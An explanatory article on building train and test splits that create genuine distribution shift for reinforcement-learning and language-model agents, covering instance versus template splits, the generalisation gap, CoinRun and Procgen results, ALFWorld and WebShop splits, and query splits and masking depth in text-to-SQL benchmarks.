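# Train and test splits that create real distribution shift for reinforcement-learning agents

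## What a train and test split means for a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, picks an action, observes the result and sometimes receives a reward. It repeats this until it reaches the goal, fails or runs out of steps. One such attempt is called an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

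A train and test split divides the available tasks in two. The agent practises on one part, and researchers then score it on the other without letting it learn any further. This tests whether the agent learned something that carries over to unfamiliar tasks or only the answers to the ones it practised.

For years, most reinforcement-learning researchers did not use such a split. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the most common benchmarks trained and tested agents on the same environments. Researchers did know that if a game always unfolds in the same way, a program can store a sequence of button presses and replay it without looking at the screen. One such program, Brute, once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. To counter this, researchers usually added randomness at test time. They started the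 agent from an unusual position or used "sticky actions", where the game occasionally ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action.

This catches Brute, but not a neural network that has memorised its training levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) showed this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 small mazes, with 2.1 as the highest possible reward. On the simplest kind of maze, the leading agents reached 2.1 in training however many mazes they had. On new mazes, with the better of two network designs, agents trained on 10,000 mazes still averaged 2.1, while agents trained on 10 averaged −0.1. When they put overfitted agents back into their own training mazes with random starts and sticky actions, the scores stayed high. The noise pushes the agent only a little way off its usual path, and the network can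 handle that because the walls and rewards are the same as in training.

### Contexts

So the test needs different tasks, and the standard way to describe how tasks differ is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single task by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and the probabilities of the starting states. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a context, which is a hidden parameter that stays constant and affects the dynamics and rewards. In their example, a website visitor's age, location and device affect how the visitor behaves.

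*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made contexts the standard way to describe a split. In its version, the environment draws a context c from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode. The context stays fixed throughout the episode and determines everything about the task except which actions exist. It may be the random seed that generates a game level, a set of physical constants or a written instruction, and the agent may or may not observe it. To make a split, the experimenter chooses two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test.

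For example, an agent might work on the admin site of an online shop, where it can sort or filter a page of orders and a page of customers. Its tasks come from four templates. A template is a task pattern with a blank, called a slot, which here holds a date.

| | Orders | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| **Sort** | Sort the orders by date and open the first one after {date} | Sort the customers by joining date and open the first one after {date} |
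| **Filter** | Show only the orders placed after {date} | Show only the customers who joined after {date} |

Filling the slot with 3 March gives one concrete task, called an instance. The context is the template together with the date. A year of dates turns four templates into 1,460 instances, but these cover only two pages and two operations.

Real benchmarks look much like this. For *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of working website copies that includes a shop's management site, annotators wrote 241 task templates with replaceable parts, which produced 812 tasks. *WorkArena* (2024), a benchmark on the business platform ServiceNow, has 19,912 instances of only 33 tasks. The task list in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) shows a regular grid of ServiceNow tasks, with one sorting task and one filtering task for each of six lists, including incidents,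 users and hardware.

For an instance split, a designer could divide the shop's 1,460 instances by date, so that all four templates appear on both sides. A template split could reserve every "filter customers" task for the test. For a separate task set, somebody who has never seen the templates could write new requests for the site. The agent has never met the test tasks in any of these cases, but the three tests differ greatly in difficulty.

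### The generalisation gap

Kirk and colleagues measure how much an agent loses between the two sides with the generalisation gap:

GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test)

Here π is the policy and M is the whole contextual process. M|C_train is the same process restricted to the training contexts, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, and M|C_test is the equivalent for the test contexts. R is the expected return, averaged over the contexts in the set. If the shop agent gets a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, then finishing 90% of its training tasks and 60% of its test tasks gives a gap of 0.3.

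A small gap between training and test performance can be misleading. An agent that clicks at random does equally badly on the training and test tasks, so its gap is about zero. If C_train and C_test are identical, the gap is zero by construction. If the test tasks happen to be easier than the training tasks, a small gap can hide a failure to generalise. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly by their test performance and using the gap as a secondary measure. Between two agents with similar test scores, a designer may prefer the one with the smaller gap because its training score is a better guide to how it will perform elsewhere.

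### New tasks without a shift

People often confuse testing an agent on tasks it has not seen with testing it on tasks from a different distribution. Only the second is a distribution shift.

CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe and colleagues designed to test generalization, shows a gap between training and test performance without any distribution shift. A seed generates each level, and the training and test levels come from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels still did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains more generally that even when the training contexts come from the test distribution, their number is limited, and a policy that maximises its return on a small sample will fit the peculiarities of that sample. A gap therefore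 doesn't prove that there was a shift. When reading published scores, it matters more that closing the gap on this kind of split shows that an agent learned the generator's tasks, but not how it would do on tasks from anywhere else.

A train and test split creates distribution shift when a rule, rather than a random draw, decides which contexts go into each set. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) includes both kinds of split in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. It used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent on four types of chore, such as heating or cleaning an object. The agent succeeded between 67.9% and 95.5% of the time on new instances of those four types. On two types it had not trained on, it succeeded 58.1% of the time at cooling an object and 36.0% at moving two objects. Some of that drop may be due to difficulty, since moving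 two objects is more work than moving one. Still, a single success rate over "unseen tasks" would have combined the quite different results for new instances and new types.

Labels for these splits vary between papers. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* labels the two untrained chores out-of-distribution. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) labels unseen tasks in the same environment in-domain, and uses out-of-domain only for environments that the agent did not train in. The same cooling task would get opposite labels in the two papers, so a reader has to look at how the designer built the split.

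### Interpolation, combination and extrapolation

When contexts have some structure, we can say where a test context lies relative to the training ones. Kirk and colleagues use a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. The training contexts form an L when friction is plotted against gravity.

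A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 lies on the L, so it is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination, because the agent has trained with each value but never with both together. A test with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training range. A test can also extrapolate on one factor while staying within the training range on another.

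*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) adds the condition that the training and test sets must share no context, though their ranges may overlap. Current work often keeps a separate test set for each relation between training and test contexts, as *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) does for interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation can still involve a distribution shift. If an agent trains on friction values below 0.6 and above 0.9 and is tested on the values in between, the test values lie within the outer limits of the training range, but the two distributions do not overlap.

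On the shop site, the date is an ordered factor. Training on most days of a year and testing on the remaining days is interpolation, and testing on dates ten years later is extrapolation. The operation and the page are unordered factors, because nothing lies between orders and customers, for example. Holding out "filter customers" tests a new combination, since the agent has filtered orders and has sorted customers in training. Holding out every customer task is extrapolation along an unordered factor, because the agent can't learn from training where the customers page is or what is on it.

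Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to rise roughly from interpolation on an ordered factor, to new combinations that involve an unordered factor, to extrapolation on an ordered factor, to extrapolation on an unordered one. They see no reason to expect a standard policy to handle entirely unseen values without some prior knowledge. Random seeds do not fit this scheme. Level 812 of a generated game is not meaningfully between levels 811 and 813, so a designer who controls only the seed can choose how many levels to train on and little else.

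### Which part of the task changes

Two splits can both be extrapolation and still test different abilities, because different parts of the task have changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of interaction into components, each with its own generating rule. Four of them belong to the task:

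- the start state, for instance an orders page that opens with 10,000 rows where it used to have 50
- the observation, meaning how the same state appears to the agent, as when screenshots replace page text
- the transition dynamics, as when the filter button starts to open a confirmation box
- the reward, as when the checker begins to demand that the agent also save the filtered list

The fifth component, the implementation of the policy, is on the agent's side. It changes if, for example, the network runs at lower numerical precision.

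In this scheme, a shift occurs only when one of the rules changes. Obstacles that move one cell per step by a fixed rule make every moment look different without creating a shift. A shift would occur if the obstacles started moving randomly instead.

Naming the component matters because agents that withstand one change can fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues reworked published results on a simulated robot hand, comparing each method's test success with an approximate training score read off published curves. Under the harder changes of colour, which they count as part of the start state, the method PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate and the method SGQN lost 64%. Under the harder changes of camera position, an observation shift, PIE-G lost 81% and SGQN 43%. Which of the two is more "robust to distribution shift" therefore depends on the component that changes. Benchmarks also cover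 the components unevenly. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 76% vary the state and only 35% vary the dynamics.

The shop example is hard to classify under this scheme. The site behaves identically under all four templates, and only the instruction the agent reads and the condition for earning the reward differ. A held-out template is a start-state shift if the instruction counts as part of the start state, and a reward shift if it doesn't. Either label is defensible, so it is safer to state exactly what changed.

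### Held out of which training

Everything so far assumes that C_train contains all the data the agent has learned from. That is true of a maze agent that starts from random weights, but a language-model agent has already learned from a large amount of other data before reinforcement learning begins.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in one of five text environments at a time and tested them in all five. They call an environment held-out if the agent did no reinforcement learning in it, and they measure gains against the same model before that training. After the larger model trained in WebShop, a shopping environment, its score there rose from 28.6 to 86.5, and its scores in the four held-out environments rose by an average of 4.75 points. One of the four, a grid world called BabyAI where the agent follows written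 instructions, was already fairly familiar to the model, which scored 67.0 in it before any reinforcement learning.

For a language-model agent, "held out" usually means excluded only from the reinforcement-learning stage. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) stresses that pretraining text is vast and opaque, so nobody can say exactly what the model had already learned before that stage. A model pretrained on the manual for the shop's software may find the customers page on its first attempt, even if every customer task was in the test split.

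## Holding out instances: new seeds, levels and slot values

The simplest way to build a test is to produce many instances with one generator, set some aside and train on the rest. For the shop site, a designer could pick 73 of the year's 365 dates at random and hold out every instance that uses them, leaving 1,168 instances for training and 292 for testing. Only the date is then new in a test task. If the designer instead shuffles all 1,460 instances and sets 292 aside, even the dates are rarely new, because nearly every test date also occurs in training with another template.

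Game designers do the same with seeds. Procgen is a collection of games with generated levels, and researchers usually train on seeds 0 to 199 of a game and test on seeds from 200 upwards, as in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). Splitting by number is safe there because neighbouring seeds are unrelated, but it is riskier with a list of tasks. If the shop's instances are grouped by template in a file, holding out the first 365 accidentally creates a template split by removing a whole template from training.

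### How many levels CoinRun agents needed

The classic measurements come from CoinRun, a game in which the character starts at the far left of each level and the only reward is a single coin at the far right. The obstacles in between, some moving, kill the character on contact. Each level has a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number and size of its sections and how often obstacles appear.

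Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in how many levels they could practise on. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. All of them trained for 256 million steps, which gave the ninth agent about two million levels. An agent with only 100 levels would have replayed each one roughly 20,000 times. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets, and did so for two network designs, a small three-layer network and a larger one called IMPALA. These are the average percentages of levels that the agents solved:

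| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks were almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. IMPALA needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap below two percentage points, and the small network needed 16,000.

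The number of training levels needed to close the gap also depends on the game. In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues found a gap of 24 points with 1,000 training mazes, 5.6 points with 32,000, and none with 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the gap closed at 25,600 levels, where agents scored 12.2 on both training and test levels. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored 15.9 on new ones, so an agent with no gap can still have a lot of room to improve on the generator's levels.

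The size of a gap is therefore partly the designer's choice. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, recommended 500 training levels per game because agents start to generalise at around that number. Many current papers use 200, so a published gap means little unless the paper also gives the number of training levels.

It also helps to know what an agent would score by acting at random. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this for eight Procgen games. On new CoinRun levels, random play earned an average return of 3.28. After a fairly short training run, agents earned 5.72 when they drew each action from their policy's probabilities, but only 3.57 when they always took the most probable action. The networks and levels were the same in both tests, so whether the agents looked better than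 chance depended on how the test code selected actions.

### What new levels can and cannot expose

An instance split is good at showing when agents have memorised their training levels, as the maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed. Keshari's results for Heist, another Procgen game, also show this clearly. After 8 million steps of training, agents scored 2.88 on new levels, no better than the 3.15 from random play. Training for 25 million steps raised their return on the training levels to 6.94, about twice what random play earned there, but their return on new levels didn't change.

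An instance split cannot expose reliance on a feature that all levels share. A habit that works on every level raises the training and test scores equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so on every level the generator can produce, an agent that has learned to run right and avoid obstacles earns the same reward as one that has learned to look for the coin. Since more held-out seeds can't be used to distinguish the two agents, a later experiment moved the coin. Similarly, if the filter button on the shop site is always third from the left, an agent that clicks the third button without reading its label scores just as well when the dates change.

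*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that training on generated levels stopped agents from overfitting to a small fixed set but could leave them overfitted to the generator, which it called overfitting "on a higher level". How well the agents played human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had supplied the training levels.

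### Instance splits in language-model agents

Researchers who train language-model agents in 2026 still divide tasks this way. One common benchmark is *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), built from 1.18 million real Amazon products and 12,087 written instructions. For each instruction, a worker looked at a product and wrote a request that gave some of its attributes, the options to select and a price limit. The agent's reward is the share of those requirements that its purchase meets, reduced if it bought the wrong type of product.

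The requests vary a lot, but every task uses the same search engine, the same four kinds of page and the same scoring rule. A fixed routine that searches for the exact words of the instruction and buys the first result scored 45.6 out of 100, but fully satisfied only 9.6% of the requests.

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, split WebShop by task number, using tasks 0 to 499 as the test set and drawing the training and validation tasks from the rest. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) also has a fixed test set of 500 tasks, with 1,920 others for collecting demonstrations and 680 for developing one component of the system. These 3,100 tasks share a reduced catalogue of 1,000 products, so unless the split was by product, many test products were probably also targets in the other tasks.

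The household simulator *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) has a stricter official split, with 3,553 training tasks and two test sets. The 140 "seen" tasks repeat a combination of chore, object, destination and room from training, but with the objects in different places. The 134 "unseen" tasks take place in rooms that do not appear in training. This is a real distribution shift, because a rule decides which rooms are used for training and which for testing, but it is a shift in layout. All six types of chore occur in all three sets, so an agent that has learned to heat food in one kitchen only has to find the microwave in another. Shridhar and colleagues' agent, trained on all six types in the text version, solved 40% of the seen tasks and 35% of the unseen ones.

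Shao and colleagues made a larger ALFWorld test of 500 tasks that covers all six types of chore. Only 109 of the tasks come from an official split called new_std, and the other 391 come from train_valid, the pool that also supplied the training tasks. *Harness-R1* uses reinforcement learning to train a model that edits the code around the acting agent and leaves the agent unchanged. In a separate comparison, Shao and colleagues trained the acting agent directly on successful attempts from the training tasks, and its success rate on this test rose from 40.6% to 71.2%. The test compares methods fairly because they are all tested on the same tasks, but it gives much less information about how well they would work on a type of chore outside these six.

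A designer can make an instance split harder by reserving particular slot values for evaluation. ScienceWorld, a text simulator by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), has 30 kinds of school science task, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The tasks have 7,200 variations in total, which differ in the objects involved, the starting place and the contents of the rooms. Half the variations of each kind are for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing. Wang and colleagues sorted the variations before splitting them, so that some substances, animals and plants appear only in the development and test sets.

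*Learn from Move* (2026) tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, using new seeds in every test episode. In one group of tasks, 75 episodes use shape categories from training and 75 use categories the agent has not trained on. Comparing the two sets shows how much of any drop in performance comes from the new categories rather than the new seeds.

### Dividing the same tasks by group

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* that the official ALFWorld and ScienceWorld test splits are too similar to the training tasks. Their first piece of evidence is that a simple method does well. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on successful demonstrations, using supervised learning with no trial and error. The model then solved 94.1% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks, while a rule-based expert solved 89.6%.

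Ferraz and colleagues then regrouped the same tasks by type of chore. The "easy" group covers placing an object, cleaning and placing one, and examining one under a lamp. The "hard" group covers heating an object, cooling one, and moving two. This time they trained the models only on the 1,748 easy training tasks and tested them on all 134 tasks of the official unseen set, of which 73 are easy and 61 are hard. The table gives success rates in percent.

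| Model | Easy, before training | Easy, after | Hard, before training | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 8.2 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 1.4 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 35.6 | 86.3 | 23.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 6.8 | 98.6 | 3.3 | 23.0 |

Qwen 2.5-7B improved only on the types of chore it had practised. It went from completing 26 of the 73 easy tasks to completing 63, and from 14 of the 61 hard ones to 13.

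This division changes the difficulty of the test tasks as well as their type. In the columns for untrained models, all four did worse on the hard group. But difficulty can't explain most of the drop. When Qwen 2.5-7B scored 94.1% on the official split, it failed only about eight of the 134 tasks. Even if all eight were hard ones, it solved around 53 of the 61 hard tasks, or 87%. The same model can do these chores well when it has demonstrations of them, but the new division left it without practice on those types.

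Ferraz and colleagues suspect that Qwen 2.5-7B had been exposed to ALFWorld tasks, or something very similar, before they trained it. Before their training, it solved 29.9% of the tasks, compared with 5.2% for its close relative Qwen 2.5-7B-1M. If they are right, its 23% on hard tasks at that stage is partly recall. The case against the official split is weaker for ScienceWorld, where new instances alone were still difficult after simple fine-tuning. The best of the four models, trained on 17 easy kinds of task, solved 43.5% of new instances of those kinds and 14.1% of the hard kinds.

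Reinforcement learning may also carry over better than imitation. Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on easy WebShop tasks, and its score on hard WebShop tasks rose by 60.1 points. Hard WebShop tasks use the same pages and procedure as easy ones, while heating an object in ALFWorld requires an action that none of the easy chores involve, so this gain doesn't directly contradict the ALFWorld results. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* provides a closer comparison, because it trained an agent by reinforcement learning on four of ALFWorld's chores. On the two chores the agent had not practised, cooling an object and moving two objects, it did better than any of the fine-tuned models in the table did on the hard group, but it had practised heating, which is very similar to cooling.

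### When new instances are the right test

An instance split is still the right test when the agent's real work will come from the same generator as its training tasks. Suppose the shop's staff only make the four requests in the example, each time with a new date. A template split would then test the agent on a request it had never practised. That will not happen in this shop, so the score would underestimate how well the agent will do there.

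Drawing test instances at random also makes the average score an unbiased estimate of the agent's average over everything the generator can produce, and the estimate's precision is easy to calculate. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.2 percentage points for an agent that solves half of 500 tasks. Designers cannot make a similar calculation for types of task that nobody sampled.

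Instance splits can't be defended as a way to predict performance on other kinds of task. Ferraz and colleagues want agents that can perform a broad range of tasks in their environment, including ones they haven't practised, and testing on new instances is too weak for that purpose. An instance split can even show steady improvement while performance elsewhere gets worse. In preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, agents' scores on the kind of task they were training on rose during reinforcement learning, while their scores in environments they had not trained in fell.

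Performance can also hold up outside the generator. Yao and colleagues tested agents trained in WebShop on the real amazon.com and ebay.com, where the agents performed about as well as in the simulator. The researchers could not have predicted this from the agents' score on held-out WebShop instructions, so they had to test outside the generator to find out.

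## Holding out templates: how the groups are built

An instance split puts every kind of task in both the training and test sets. To test an agent on a kind of task it has never practised, a designer has to hold out whole groups of tasks, and must first decide which tasks belong to the same group. Different groupings of the same tasks can produce very different tests.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) builds tests for programs that predict how the road users around a self-driving car will move. This is not reinforcement learning, but the paper's method for splitting tasks works for any collection of tasks. One function, c, turns each task s into a description c(s). A second function, f, uses that description to label the task "seen" or "unseen". Researchers train and validate on the seen tasks and keep the unseen ones for the test.

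In one benchmark, c counts the road users that don't affect the car's behaviour, and f holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest counts. In another, c scores how relevant a scene is to the car's safety, and f again holds out the top 15%. In the third, c converts the road map into a list of numbers that describes its layout, and f groups the maps into clusters and holds out the clusters most clearly separated from the rest. All three benchmarks use the same roughly 45,000 recorded scenes. A designer can replace either c or f without changing the other.

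Navarro and colleagues also made a random split for comparison. With that split, the error in a vehicle's predicted final position was on average 0.6% higher on the test set than on the validation set across five prediction programs. When they held out the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, it was 21% higher. They also removed those road users from the test scenes, which may account for part of the rise.

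In a template split, c replaces each task with its template, and f assigns each template to a side.

### From a list of tasks to a split

On the shop's admin site, where an agent can sort or filter a page of orders and a page of customers, the procedure looks like this:

1. Mask the slot values. "Show only the customers who joined after 3 March" becomes "Show only the customers who joined after {date}".
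2. Merge the tasks that are now identical. The 1,460 instances collapse into four groups of 365.
3. Assign whole groups to the test. Suppose the designer picks "filter customers".
4. Set aside other groups for validation, meaning the tasks that researchers use during development, for example to decide which saved version of an agent to keep.
5. Compare the sizes of the groups. If they are very uneven, balance them. If there are only a few, rotate them through the test.

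Merging is trivial here because a generator wrote the tasks. When people write them, two requests can be worded differently and still mean the same thing, as with "Show only the orders placed after 3 March" and "Hide every order up to 3 March". If the two are in separate groups, one can go into the training set and the other into the test set. Comparing the tasks' solutions is therefore safer than comparing their wording.

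Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, did this for text-to-SQL, the translation of ordinary questions into queries in the database language SQL. They grouped the questions by their queries. Since the same query can be written in several ways, they first put its fields, tables and conditions in alphabetical order and standardised names and capital letters. They still found 141 sets of equivalent queries by hand in ATIS, a collection of questions about flights, affecting 380 queries. Without this manual step, many of these equivalent queries could have ended up on opposite sides of the split.

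If a researcher validates on the test templates and keeps whichever version of the agent does best, the final score will be too high because the test has been used for development. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* by choosing between versions on new instances of the training tasks. However, the version that does best on familiar templates may not do best on new ones.

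*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) instead holds out separate query structures for validation and test in three of its four datasets. In these datasets, 60% of the structures occur in training, validation and test, 20% occur only in validation, and 20% occur only in the test. A researcher can then tune a system on structures absent from training without exposing the ones reserved for the test.

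Reserving separate templates for validation leaves fewer tasks for training, and in a small collection it can also change what the test measures. With "filter customers" in the shop's test, three templates remain. If the designer reserves "sort customers" for validation, the agent never practises on the customers page, and if the designer reserves "filter orders", it never practises filtering. Reserving "sort orders" is the only choice that keeps both pages and both operations in training, so that "filter customers" still tests a new combination of the two. This split has 730 instances for training and 365 each for validation and test.

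The shop's groups are all the same size, which is rare in real collections. In WikiSQL, a collection of 80,654 questions about Wikipedia tables, more than half the questions lead to queries with the same structure, so whichever side of the split gets that group will consist mostly of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *CSS*, a collection of Chinese questions about medical databases, by generating exactly ten examples from each of 434 templates.

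Where there are few groups, a designer can divide them into folds, test on each fold in turn and train afresh on the others each time. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues prepared folds for four small collections. One of them, about restaurants, has 378 questions but only 23 distinct queries. The shop is more extreme, with only four templates. Its 365 test instances would give a precise success rate for "filter customers", but they all come from that one template, so they would be very little help in estimating how much success varies between new templates. Rotation would at least produce a score for each template.

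### The query split and its lookup baseline

Before 2018, the standard text-to-SQL splits divided pairs of questions and SQL queries between training and test. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues call this a question split. It can put "What states border Texas?" in training and "What states border Massachusetts?" in test, although their queries differ only in the state's name. Their query split puts all questions whose queries match after masking values such as state names in the same set.

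The lookup baseline is a deliberately simple solver built to show what the question split was missing. It stores every masked query from the training set as a template. Given a new question, a small neural network picks one of these templates and marks the words in the question that should fill its slots. The baseline cannot compose a query that doesn't fit a stored template.

They compared the lookup baseline with several networks that write a query piece by piece and so can, in principle, produce one that never occurred in training. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the baseline and one such network, which can also copy words from the question.

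| Collection | Questions per distinct query | Lookup, question split | Lookup, query split | Network, question split | Network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS | 5.6 | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57 | 0 | 71 | 20 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52 | 0 | 59 | 5 |
| Academic | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

The baseline scores zero on the query split because the templates it needs for the test questions never occur in training. On the question split, it can succeed whenever the right template also occurs in training. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues calculated how well it would do if it always chose the right template and filled the slots correctly. It would reach 100% on Advising and Restaurants, 84% on Scholar, 78% on GeoQuery and 69% on ATIS. Most of the test questions in these five collections therefore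 required no new query template.

On Advising, a collection of students' questions about university courses, the network learned something close to lookup. Of its 705 answers on the query split, only five were correct, and 675 reproduced some other known query except for the names. On ATIS it recombined parts of queries more often and got about a third of the answers right.

The two splits are almost the same for Academic, which has 196 questions and 185 distinct queries, so nearly every group contains a single question. That explains why accuracy drops only from 81% to 74%, but not why 74% is so high. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that Academic's questions are easier. All of them start with "return me", followed by the wanted field and sometimes a few conditions. The lack of repetition doesn't seem to be the reason, because accuracy on the query split stayed the same or fell when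 they cut four other collections down to one question per query.

All of this is supervised learning, in which the networks train on questions paired with correct queries, without rewards or an environment to explore. Researchers took the idea of holding out templates from this kind of work and applied it to agent benchmarks. They also use it for programs that plan how a database should run its queries. In text-to-SQL, the right template and slot values give the complete answer, but an agent that recognises a familiar template may still have to find its way through an unfamiliar room or page.

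*Multi²* (2026), a paper on a system of cooperating language-model agents, labels a test task in-distribution if its goal template occurred in training and out-of-distribution if the template was held out. In-distribution tasks may still differ from the training tasks in where the agent starts and where objects are. In ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science tasks, tasks with different official split labels could share a template, so the researchers had to match each test task against the training data themselves.

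### How much to mask

The query split masks only values, such as the name of a state. GeoQuery, a collection of questions about US geography, includes one about the rivers that run through Florida and another about the cities in Alabama. After masking, their queries still belong to different groups because one searches the river table and the other searches the city table. If the designer also masks the names of tables and columns, both queries become "select a field from a table where a field equals a value" and have to go on the same side of the split.

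Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, mask to this second depth. They point out that earlier template splits masked only values, so queries with an identical structure could occur in both training and test as long as they used different tables or columns. Counts by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues show how much the depth can matter:

| Collection | Questions | Groups with values masked | Groups with table and column names masked too |
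|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 4,570 | 211 | 174 |
| ATIS | 5,280 | 947 | 751 |
| GeoQuery | 877 | 246 | 98 |
| WikiSQL | 80,654 | 77,840 | 488 |

The choice makes little difference for Advising, but masking only values in WikiSQL leaves almost as many groups as questions. A "query split" would then divide the questions almost at random, and nearly every structure would appear on both sides of the split.

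Masking more does not guarantee a hard test. Somov and Tutubalina tested their template split on PAUQ, a corrected version of a widely used text-to-SQL collection. T5-large, a fairly small language model, answered 69% of the questions correctly, and a system built on GPT-4 answered 86%. They also split PAUQ by length, with the shorter queries in training and the longer ones in the test. Although every word and symbol in the test queries also occurred in training, T5-large scored only 24% and the GPT-4 system 66%. Here c returns a query's length instead of its template, and this change lowered T5-large's score by 45 points. None of their splits divides PAUQ at random, so it is unclear how much the template split itself lowers accuracy.

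Designers of agent benchmarks face the same choice, though they seldom describe it as masking. Vattikonda and colleagues train web agents on 24 tasks from WorkArena, a benchmark on a business platform, and test them on seven others. One test task is sorting the list of assets, and the training tasks include filtering that list and sorting five others. Another is filtering the list of incidents, and the training tasks include sorting that list and filtering five others. Two test tasks involve ordering a product, and seven training tasks involve ordering other products. A fifth test task is creating a user, and the training tasks include creating four other kinds of record.

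If the designers had masked the names of lists, products and records, these five tasks would have merged with training groups. The other two are impersonating another user and reading the smallest and largest values from a chart, and one training task already involves reading a single value from a chart. The seven tasks are new in the same sense as "filter customers" is new on the shop site. They are a reasonable test of whether an agent can apply a familiar operation to a different list, but a reader told only that they were "held-out tasks" could easily imagine something much less familiar.

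Masking too much can also remove a whole operation from training. On the shop site, masking the date gives four groups. Masking the page as well leaves two, one for sorting and one for filtering, and holding out the filtering group removes all practice at filtering. A text-to-SQL collection with hundreds of structures can lose some of them and still include every SQL keyword in training, but a grid of two pages and two operations is too small to lose a row. How much to mask depends on what the designer wants to claim. To claim that an agent copes with new operations, the designer should mask the page and hold out an operation. To claim that it copes with new pages, the designer should mask the operation and hold out a page. To test combinations of the two, it is better to mask neither. Compound-based splits extend this last approach by keeping the parts equally common in training and test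 while changing how they combine.

The notation used to compare tasks can also make the groups too small. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated their experiment on ATIS and GeoQuery with logical forms, a different way of writing down what a question means. "What state has the largest capital" and "Which state's capital city is the largest" share an SQL query but have different logical forms, so this version had more groups. Moving from the question split to the query split now had little effect on accuracy. This may be partly because near-duplicates fell on opposite sides of the split. The researchers also think that logical forms, which follow the wording more closely than SQL does, encourage a network to learn how the parts fit together. The result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

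### Keeping every template on both sides

Some designers deliberately hold out no templates. *EHRSQL* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) is a text-to-SQL benchmark for hospital records, built from a poll of 222 staff at a Korean university hospital. The replies yielded 174 templates for questions that the database can answer and 56 for questions that it cannot. People and language models then paraphrased each template dozens of times. Every answerable template occurs in training, validation and test, but each paraphrase occurs in only one of the three.

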